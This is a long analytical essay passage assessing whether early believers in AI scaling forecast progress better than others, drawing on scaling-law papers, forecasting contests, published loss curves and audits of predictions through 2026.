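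Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed a contradiction in their scaling laws. Because data grew so slowly under their rule, their formula for compute eventually predicted a lower loss than their formula for data allowed. The two predictions crossed at about a trillion parameters and 8.6 × 10^23 operations, roughly three times the compute of GPT-3, give or take a factor of ten. They concluded that the laws must break down by that point, and conjectured that language models of this type might reach their best performance there. Anyone who took the conjecture literally would have expected scaling to stop improving these models somewhere between a third of GPT-3's compute and thirty times it. Outside estimates put GPT-4's compute above that range, and GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3. Under DeepMind's rule, data grows as fast as the model, so most of the contradiction disappears.

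### Does being wrong in detail count against an edge?

The mistake delayed developers less than one might expect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at 2023 levels of compute, switching to DeepMind's rule gave the same benefit as 3.7 times the compute. Compute for notable models was growing about 4.1 times a year, so following the wrong recipe exactly would have set developers back by about eleven months. Nobody knows whether they followed it exactly.

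An eleven-month error matters little to someone asking whether models will improve over a decade, but it would matter a good deal to someone deciding how much data to buy or forecasting when the supply of text will run out. Kaplan and colleagues had therefore earned trust on the long-term trend but not on questions about data. They do deserve some credit for publishing a formula precise enough for a rival to refute within about two years, because a general belief in scale would have been too vague to correct.

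Researchers are still correcting the details. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepMind's formula is inaccurate when a model is very large or very small for its amount of training data, because the formula treats the benefits of size and data as independent. The paper corrected this by restoring part of Kaplan's original equation. The new version cut the average error for the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7% on one set of training runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another. At the scale of the largest current models, the two formulas' estimates of how much data each parameter should get differ by a factor of 100.

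Such errors can cost little in practice. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, calculate that a bias in one popular way of fitting the curves would waste about $1.4 million on a training run the size of Meta's Llama 3. Many developers now deliberately depart from DeepMind's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model with far more training is cheaper to run. Neither the fitting errors nor the departures from DeepMind's rule have overturned the claim that loss falls with scale.

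Amodei's 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter little next to compute and data held up less well. Gundlach and colleagues tested it by removing improvements from a small modern network one at a time. Most helped less than doubling the compute would, and together they helped less than a tenfold increase would, which supports the hypothesis. But the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017, helped far more. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that by 2023 an LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, would have needed 352 times as much compute to match it. They extrapolated that figure from very small models, so it is rough.

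If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it takes more than four years to grow 352-fold. Without the transformer, the bet might have taken until the late 2020s to look as good as it did in 2023, if anyone had kept funding it. Amodei had first seen scaling in the older kind of network, and he acknowledged to Patel in 2023 that the slope would have been different with an LSTM. He was right that the same basic approach would keep working as networks grew, but the timing depended a lot on the transformer, one clever idea from another company.

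### Trusting a law that nobody can explain

When Patel asked why scaling works, Amodei said that nobody knows and that it is almost entirely an empirical fact. He guessed that language has a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer, subtler ones, so each tenfold increase in scale might capture more of the tail. He could not explain why the improvement is so smooth.

Researchers have since made some progress in explaining the scaling laws. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use two measurable properties of text to predict how fast loss falls with more data. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get farther apart, and the second is how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. The predictions closely match experiments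 with small models on two text datasets. This is broadly in line with Amodei's guess. However, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) derives a power law from the mathematics of the network, even when the data has no such structure, and describes the origin of the laws as still under debate.

The believers lacked an explanation, but it can be right to rely on a pattern before anyone can explain it. Kaplan and colleagues aptly compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without mentioning molecules. Robert Boyle published the relation between pressure and volume in 1662, and people used it successfully for about two centuries before physicists explained it with the statistics of molecules. But a real gas departs from the law when it is close to turning into a liquid, and no one could have predicted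 this from Boyle's formula alone.

The believers won by extrapolating a pattern they could not explain. It had held across several fields and many orders of magnitude, which was a good reason to expect it to hold for the next order of magnitude. That is a much weaker reason to expect it to hold all the way to human-level AI, because without an explanation nobody can say where it will stop. Amodei acknowledged this in 2023, when he told Patel that "we could hit a wall tomorrow", though he would have been very surprised if that had happened.

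### Steinhardt's forecasting contests

If the believers succeeded partly because they knew the field, then people who know AI should beat good general forecasters on questions about it. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. In August 2021 his group offered prizes to forecasters on the platform Hypermind for predicting the highest scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, which consists of mathematics contest problems for strong secondary-school students.

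| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, they were superforecasters who had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. One of the surprises, the MMLU score, came from Chinchilla, a model trained with a corrected version of the believers' recipe.

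Google announced Minerva, the model that raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50%, on the day the forecasting question closed. If the announcement had come a day later, the same forecast would have been too optimistic. Either way, the forecasters badly underestimated the pace of progress, since they had not expected a score of 52% until 2025.

Knowledge of the field did not help much in this first round. Steinhardt found the forecasts for MATH surprisingly high, and believed that most of his colleagues would have predicted even lower scores than he would have.

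He did much better the next year. In July 2022 he published his own probabilities for June 2023. When that month came, the MATH record was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his range, and the MMLU record was 86.4%, slightly above the middle of his range for that benchmark. The crowd on Metaculus gave similar forecasts and did a little better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters had an extra month and could read his reasoning, but they again set their range for MMLU far too low, though they did well on MATH. In the existential-risk tournament held that year, AI experts also seemed to forecast these benchmarks better than superforecasters did.

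When Steinhardt wrote, Hypermind's middle forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. He pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models, Chinchilla and Minerva, would give about 74.2%. His estimate drew on knowledge of the field that even a well-calibrated forecaster could not get by extending a line through past scores.

Steinhardt then checked his reasons as well as his numbers, which few forecasters do. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH in advance. He later guessed that the gain of about 18 points included 8 from training the model on solutions written out step by step, 5 from a larger model, 4 from a better balance of model size and data, and 2 from more data, with 1 point lost because the model was trained on less specialised mathematics. Most of these were on his list in some form. He had forgotten that larger models would also get more data, which is close to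 the mistake Kaplan and colleagues made. For MMLU, he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models.

This roughly passes the test, but the sample is tiny. Both of the 2023 records came from GPT-4 or a version of it, so the two questions were not fully independent. Steinhardt had also received a year of feedback and had practised estimating his own uncertainty. The Metaculus crowd's success is hard to classify because forecasters there choose their questions, and those who choose AI probably follow it closely. Its wider record on AI is less impressive. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites an earlier finding that Metaculus was less accurate on some sets of AI questions than on its questions overall.

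Forecasters have since caught up to some extent. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, but the forecast on a test of hacking skills was still 20 points too low. The forecasting contests suggest knowing the field helps, especially just after something important has changed, but they don't show that the famous believers know more than other specialists.

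### The case against deferring to insiders

Late in 2024, after reports that the leading companies' newest models had disappointed, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that journalists and policymakers should stop deferring to AI insiders. Insiders know things the public doesn't, but so many companies are close to the state of the art that this knowledge puts them at most a few months ahead, which hardly matters for a forecast three years out. Extending a trend takes little technical skill, and universities have as much of that skill as companies. Insiders therefore have only a small advantage in forecasting, and they have a large incentive to say whatever is good for business.

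They are mostly right about private information today. GPT-4 finished training seven months before its release. Seven months can be decisive for a question about the following year. One participant withdrew from Hypermind's MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score. But seven months is only a fifth of a three-year period. Andrews gives a recent example of how short the lead can be: in 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws, and within weeks people were finding similar flaws with tools that anyone could use.

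Insiders had a longer lead when the believers made their bet. Amodei had his evidence by 2017, but Kaplan and colleagues did not publish the curves for language models until 2020. We can't assume that insiders are still years ahead.

The claim about expertise seems too strong, because extending a trend is easy but someone has to choose which trend to extend. The paper that introduced MATH reported that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and said that if this continued, scale alone would not be enough and the field would need better algorithms. Planned Obsolescence takes this as a sign that the researchers expected slow progress. The conditional claim held up rather well, because Minerva combined scale with specialised training data and better ways of producing answers. It was hard to know how close those improvements were, and people who worked on language models were better placed to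 know than someone with a chart of past scores.

Narayanan and colleagues argue more convincingly that technical people neglect business and politics. They say the most important question was whether further scaling would make commercial sense, which machine-learning skill does little to answer. Gwern's record fits this argument, since he understood the technology well but misjudged how companies would react to it.

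Incentives distort what insiders say, which makes their public forecasts weaker evidence of what they believe. Suppose an executive who privately expects scaling to continue says so in public 95% of the time, and one who privately expects it to stall still says it will continue 70% of the time. The optimistic forecast then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. Narayanan and colleagues give the example of Sutskever, who promoted scaling while OpenAI needed money for it. Later, when he ran a start-up with far less computing power than its rivals, he called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said that age was over. Both positions suited his interests at the time. But he may have changed his mind because the evidence changed, as a good forecaster should, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

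A statement is more credible when the speaker had nothing obvious to gain from it, as when Amodei told Patel in 2023 that the scaling laws were starting to bend and that his own theories had mostly been wrong. The need to raise money also can't explain why he believed in scaling at Baidu, years before he had a company to finance. Academic incentives favoured original ideas over larger networks, so they probably biased some of the sceptics as well.

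Insiders' spending may be a better guide than their statements. Fortune (2026) reports that Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not spending more on computing power, given his forecasts. Amodei replied that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company. His caution suggests that he would not stake the company on the dates in his forecasts, and readers planning around those dates might be equally careful. It doesn't show that he doubts the forecasts themselves, since a person can be sure that a technology is coming but unsure when customers will pay for it.

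Narayanan and colleagues also propose grading every prediction about AI that prominent insiders made over the past ten years, which would be more informative than any argument about motives.

### Forecasting something and then building it

Amodei and Sutskever predicted that larger models would be better, then helped raise the money and build them, so one might reasonably ask whether they foresaw the result or just brought it about.

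Suppose, for example, that a believer and an outsider agree that scaling has a 50% chance of working if someone tries it. The outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone will pay for the attempt, and so puts the chance of success at 10%. The believer is about to start raising the money and thinks there is an 80% chance of getting it, and so puts the chance of success at 40%. When scaling succeeds, the believer's forecast looks four times as good, even though the two agreed about neural networks and their forecasts differed only because of the believer's plans. Some of the credit for Amodei's even odds in 2019 may also come from such plans, if the field's doubts were partly about whether anyone would pay.

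Money probably made little difference for GPT-3, since several companies could have afforded to train it. It mattered more for GPT-4. Microsoft put a billion dollars into OpenAI in 2019, although, according to Andrews, Bill Gates warned Microsoft's chief executive that he would waste it. OpenAI needed persuasion to get that money and engineering skill to turn it into a working model. These abilities are impressive, but they are not foresight.

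However, effort could not have made the hypothesis true. If loss had stopped falling at the size of GPT-2, spending more on larger models would not have lowered it, just as a billion euros did not produce Markram's artificial brain. Brockman learned this from Dota. He set dates by which the program should beat particular players, and the plan "did not work at all". "You can't will it into existence," he told Collison. The team could decide which experiments to run by a certain date, but not how good the program would be.

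Better evidence comes from people who had not made the bet. By 2022 several organisations besides OpenAI had trained very large language models. One was DeepMind. Gwern attributed a much weaker version of the hypothesis to DeepMind, which had no reason to want OpenAI's theory to succeed. Yet it found the same steady fall in loss with scale across more than 400 models, while showing that OpenAI had misjudged the balance between model size and training data. So the believers had discovered something about neural networks that held regardless of who built them.

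If a hypothesis is loose enough, though, its supporters can save it through effort. In 2023 Patel asked Amodei what he would conclude if scaling stalled before human-level intelligence. Amodei said he would suspect the training objective, because predicting every word equally well might drown out the rare words that matter most, and would then try some form of reinforcement learning. In 2026 he told Patel that reinforcement learning had been part of the hypothesis since 2017, as another objective that could scale. That may well be true, but if the hypothesis covers any objective that scales, its supporters can replace whatever stops working and still say they were right.

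The narrower claim, that pretraining loss would keep falling as compute grew, could not be rescued in that way, and the believers deserve credit for foreseeing it. The broader claim succeeded partly because the believers were good at getting around obstacles. That skill is a good reason to expect Anthropic or OpenAI to get past the next technical problem, but it helps little in predicting things that neither company builds.

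## Whether the record held when the source of progress changed

A regime is a period in which the same causes drive progress, so a trend fitted to one part of it holds in another. Suppose the village drills wells on Dev's advice for ten years, then starts piping water from a mountain lake. Dev predicted that the village would have more water every year, and it still does. But his map of the clay doesn't help with piping water, and nobody knows whether he understands how to do that.

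The believers in scaling built their reputations between 2019 and 2023, when larger pretraining runs produced most of the gains. From late 2024, developers relied more on reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. If the believers' forecasts stayed accurate through that change, their edge extends beyond predicting the gains from larger pretraining runs.

### What "post-scaling" can mean

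People who call the present "post-scaling" may mean that larger pretraining runs no longer produce most of the gains, that no measurable input predicts the gains, or that AI systems now do much of the research behind them. The old record becomes less useful for a different reason in each case. If developers have found something else to scale, someone good at extending curves can start again with a new one. If nothing measurable predicts progress, there is no curve to extend. If AI does much of the research, progress speeds up further progress, and a curve fitted to human research may underestimate future gains.

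The best evidence comes from figures that AI companies normally keep secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Anthropic released its own figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Jared Kaplan, who was first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though compute remained perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

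OpenAI's models illustrate the point. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic keeps its own version. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives these scores alongside OpenAI's losses in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

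The o3 model scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly lower loss, gained only 10 points. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), concluded that a model's loss usually sets a minimum for its abilities but not a maximum.

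Someone who had known OpenAI's future loss curve exactly in 2023 would still have failed to predict most of the company's later progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time to reasoning and other training done after pretraining.

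The size of training runs has also become a poor guide to progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. That threshold is about 330 times the compute used to train GPT-3, but outsiders had generally assumed the models used more. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). One commenter replied there that the largest models may have exceeded it, since the claim covers only "most" models. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. The developer would still need a lot of compute to run experiments and generate training data.

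Estimates differ on how much more better methods contribute than added compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If compute also grows 4.1 times a year, as it did for notable models up to 2023, effective compute grows about 25-fold a year. Better methods then account for 56% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, a fairly narrow majority. The share may be higher at Anthropic.

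Some measurements still predict progress. Kaplan still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Amodei told Patel that in reinforcement learning, scores on maths contests and many other tasks rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training time. But as Patel pointed out, no developer has published a general scaling law for reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore have nothing like the 2020 pretraining curves, which anyone could extend.

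The link between loss and ability has also been unsteady. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's analysis found no comparable jump in the capability index.

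AI systems now contribute to research. METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that research by AI probably explained most of the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

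The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024) that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. A more mundane explanation may be that both speed-ups came from training models to reason, and Anthropic did this later.

Late 2026 is post-scaling mostly in the sense that larger pretraining runs are no longer the main source of gains. Pachocki would still emphasize pretraining, since he thinks the other methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from it. His view fits the table above if GPT-4o already had much of the ability that reinforcement learning brought out in o3. Even then, his view would not have helped a forecaster in 2024 who could see only the loss.

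### The slowdown reports of late 2024

Late in 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were having trouble with their next models. GPT-4 had finished training more than two years earlier, and no company had released a model that was clearly a generation ahead. Sutskever told Reuters that the age of scaling had given way to one of "wonder and discovery". He added that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", so he had not given up on scaling altogether.

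Narayanan and colleagues, who wanted journalists to stop deferring to such insiders, also thought it premature to declare scaling dead. They accepted that companies had trained larger models without releasing them. But a training run spread over several data centres can fail for technical reasons, and a company may hold back a model that is only slightly better while it tries to improve it. They thought easy scaling had ended with GPT-4 because models of that kind had already used most of the readily available data. Going further would take new ideas, and nobody could yet tell whether they would work.

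They expected the next gains to come from letting models compute for longer while answering. They thought progress would be quick at first, because developers had hardly begun to use the method. They also expected it to be "uneven and less predictable" than before, and to depend more on algorithms than on hardware spending.

Narayanan and colleagues had reasons to expect uneven progress. Longer reasoning helps most where a problem has a clear answer and a solution is easier to check than to find. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved a lot on GPT-4o in maths, physics and the law school admission test, but less in biology and econometrics, and almost not at all in English. Narayanan and colleagues had also studied a method in which a model keeps trying until a checker accepts its answer. In many realistic coding tasks with a slightly faulty checker, results stopped improving after about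 ten attempts. They also recalled that reinforcement learning had caused great excitement a decade earlier, when it mastered Atari games, but had then failed to spread far beyond games.

The loss data published in 2026 suggest that the news reports were accurate. OpenAI's loss hardly changed for almost three years. Three Claude models that Anthropic released between June 2024 and February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years.

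But the stall was temporary. Anthropic's loss fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and later to 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. OpenAI's fell from 0.902 for o3 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. (The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.) Raschka (2026) took OpenAI's figures as confirmation of the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. gw attributes the sudden drop to OpenAI fixing its problems and applying two years of accumulated research at once.

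These curves have weaknesses. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how GPT-4o splits text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and Anthropic's later release makes an artefact less likely, because Anthropic used different data and also found a slow decline followed by a steep one.

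Few people could have known that the stall would end. As late as May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* listed as an open question whether the returns from pretraining were "really mostly dead". The alternative was that GPT-4.5, perhaps the only model with a full tenfold increase in effective compute, had not had good enough reinforcement learning to show the gains from its pretraining.

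Sutskever's remark is hard to grade because he named neither a quantity nor a date, so he could claim either of two readings. If he meant that pretraining was finished as a source of progress, he was wrong within about eighteen months. But he may have meant that developers needed something else to scale for a while, which was right, and he said it at about the time they found it.

### Faster progress from another source

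Overall progress sped up during the stall. The best score on the capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% from October 2024. This horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

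More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* prepared the data in four ways, one of which removes that effect, and the main conclusions held in all four. The speed-up matches the arrival of reasoning models only roughly, since o1 did not come out until September 2024.

People who had said only that AI would keep getting much better were right again. Those who had expected this because larger pretraining runs would keep producing large gains were right about the progress but for the wrong reason, at least in 2024 and 2025.

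Narayanan and colleagues, who are often counted among the sceptics, forecast rather well. The early gains were fast, and according to Kaplan, better algorithms mattered more than larger training runs. Their forecast of unevenness has also held up. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with records of real work inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

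Their comparison with Atari has not held up well, though. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Narayanan and colleagues were right about the kind of field, since people can check answers in mathematics, but nothing in their essay would have led a reader to expect results on that scale within two years.

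Amodei also expects the largest gains where answers are checkable. He told Patel that half of his 10% doubt about the next ten years concerns work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He differs from Narayanan and colleagues in being almost sure that skills will carry over from checkable tasks to the rest.

### What 421 forecasters expected for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey that shows how forecasters coped just after the change. Around the start of 2025 it asked 421 people where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI helped to analyse the answers:

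| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

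The starting score of 24% on FrontierMath came from o3, which OpenAI had just announced. The previous record was 2%. The forecasters therefore already knew that reasoning models worked. Their accuracy shows that many people could find the new trend quickly after a single large jump, but not that anyone foresaw the change.

Participants went wrong on Cybench partly because some did not extend the trend and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The revenue question included an outdated starting figure. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

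Half the participants expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

On this evidence, stronger belief in rapid progress brought no advantage in predicting the following year. But the test was fairly easy, because the survey included few skeptics. Participants came mainly from the AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X, and 90% of them expected such machines by 2040. A person can also expect scores to rise and still have long timelines. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that general AI is decades away. People who agree with him dispute what benchmarks mean more than how fast scores will rise, so a survey about next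 year's scores can't settle the dispute.

### Todd's audit of the following months

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) graded a wider range of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly overestimated it a little.

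| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach a yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| AI researchers (more than 1,000, December 2024) | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem in about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |
| Company leaders | Developments due "in six months" | Took six to 18 months |
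| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% a year early, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) by the end of 2026 | 53% a year early |
| Todd | METR horizon of six hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | On track; passed three hours in April |

Todd had given a 7% chance of the mathematical breakthrough by the end of 2027. He names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as one of the few who predicted it. Gary Marcus, who had done well on his predictions for 2025, dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy". Schmidt was not among the people Gwern credited with foresight in 2020, so the most striking forecasting success since the source of progress changed belongs at least partly to someone who was not especially known for predicting earlier progress.

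One of the two reasons Todd gives for his errors is that, when he made his early forecasts, he could not tell whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last. He often split the difference, which was sensible at the time but made his forecasts too low when the faster pace continued. For example, if the old pace is 10 points a year and the new one is 19, the midpoint of 14.5 is 24% below the new pace.

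Todd's other reason was that he had misjudged the shape of the curve. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives 12% after another two years, while doubling the score every six months gives 64%. Low scores on a hard test often grow more like the doubling. Todd had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and he reports that his forecasts then improved.

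The claim that almost everyone underestimated progress is a little too broad. In August 2025 Todd expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The AI Digest's participants had already forecast 40% for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. They may have been lucky with their starting figure or trusted the new trend earlier than he did.

Even *AI 2027*, a deliberately aggressive scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It projected a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts he graded.

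### An edge, or optimism in a fast period?

By Todd's figures, a reader in 2025 who had believed the company leaders, but added up to a year to their timelines, would have done better than one who trusted the superforecasters. This doesn't show that the leaders knew more, because someone who always predicts fast progress will also beat more cautious forecasters when progress happens to be fast.

Suppose one executive always forecasts fast progress, while another studies the evidence and recognises a fast period 80% of the time. When a fast period arrives, the habitual optimist is certain to have predicted it. A correct forecast of a fast period is therefore slightly better evidence of habit than of skill, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 in favour of the careful executive. A slow period would quickly tell them apart, because the optimist would be wrong and the careful executive would usually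 be right.

AI language models have not had a slow period since the scaling bet began, at least by broad measures, but driverless cars have. Narayanan and colleagues point out that industry leaders were too optimistic about driverless cars for most of a decade, and Musk's promised robotaxis were years late. Most of the people who made those forecasts do not now run AI laboratories, so the record is a stronger reason to distrust executives in general than to distrust Amodei.

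Forecasts can also be tested on whether they get the order of events right. If four developments take 6, 12, 24 and 36 months, an executive who predicted 3, 6, 12 and 18 was too optimistic every time, but the forecasts are still very useful because anyone can double them. If another executive predicted nine months for all four, no multiplier can correct the forecasts, because that executive had no idea which development would come first. Todd's correction for company leaders ranges from one to three times the stated delay. That range is wide enough that it can hide considerable ignorance about what comes next, but the error is still far smaller than the median researcher's 28-year error on the mathematics result.

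Amodei, at least, is not always optimistic. Early in 2026 he told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, to an annual rate of $9–10 billion, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year. At the old pace, the rate would have reached roughly $53 billion by September. Todd puts it at about $65 billion, so Amodei's guess was too cautious.

He was less sure about the order of events. He said that models had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but he doubted that he would have predicted the particular success of coding. His forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months had failed for the industry as a whole, but he said it came true at Anthropic and for many people using its models. That suggests he was extrapolating from what he saw around him, much as he had at Baidu. This helped him judge where the technology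 was going but gave him a poor sense of how soon everyone else would get there.

For anyone planning now, the dates the leaders predict, with some months added, are a reasonable guide to technical progress as long as the fast pace continues, but they don't help predict when it might stop.

### Did the believers foresee the change?

Amodei says little changed, because his list of seven things that matter already allowed for reinforcement learning as a second objective to scale. He has seen little since 2017 that conflicts with the list.

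Some of his evidence doesn't depend on his memory. In 2023, a year before o1, he told Patel that he would turn to reinforcement learning if scaling stalled, and developers later did roughly that. OpenAI was also scaling reinforcement learning on Dota at the time he says he wrote the document, so it would have been odd for him to leave reinforcement learning out.

Amodei deserves less credit if his list covered nearly every possible outcome. Suppose people in 2017 had considered five routes to further progress equally likely. Naming only the right one would give a likelihood ratio of 5. A list of two that included the right one would give 2.5, and a list of four that included it would give 1.25. Amodei's list, which runs from compute and data to any objective that scales, covers most of what a developer can change about a neural network apart from its design.

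Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, make a related criticism of believers in scaling generally. The weak scaling hypothesis, as they define it, is that loss falls as a power law as compute grows. An experiment could refute it, for example if the curve flattened, but they find it uninteresting because people care about abilities rather than loss. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that no experiment could refute it, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

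They are a little careless about the weak version. They give the exponent a range of 0.1 to 0.35, but the scaling law for language models, the most famous example, has an exponent of about 0.05 and would fail by their definition. The test should be whether loss keeps following a power law, whatever the exponent. They also underrate how interesting the weak version is. If loss gives a lower bound on capabilities, as Kaplan maintains, then a forecast of falling loss is useful even to people who care only about what models can do.

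Their criticism of the strong version has held up better. According to Mowshowitz, when OpenAI published its losses, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The same was true of GPT-3. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that researchers lack good theories of what an ability is in a machine, so they cannot be sure that a test measures one. If they are right, even a believer would have trouble stating an exact forecast.

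Amodei's hypothesis also held that cleverness and new techniques matter very little, so it does rule something out. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated seems to contradict this directly, and it comes from Amodei's own company. The contradiction is smaller if much of that progress consists of better data, which is on Amodei's list. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training small models with every combination of typical designs and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

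The models were tiny, trained with at most 10^19 operations and tested on fairly easy questions, and the experiment left out reinforcement learning. Even so, it poses a problem for Amodei's hypothesis. If cleaning data and designing tasks for reinforcement learning count as clever techniques, the hypothesis made a real prediction that has turned out partly false. The hypothesis survives if they count as items on the list, but then it ruled out very little.

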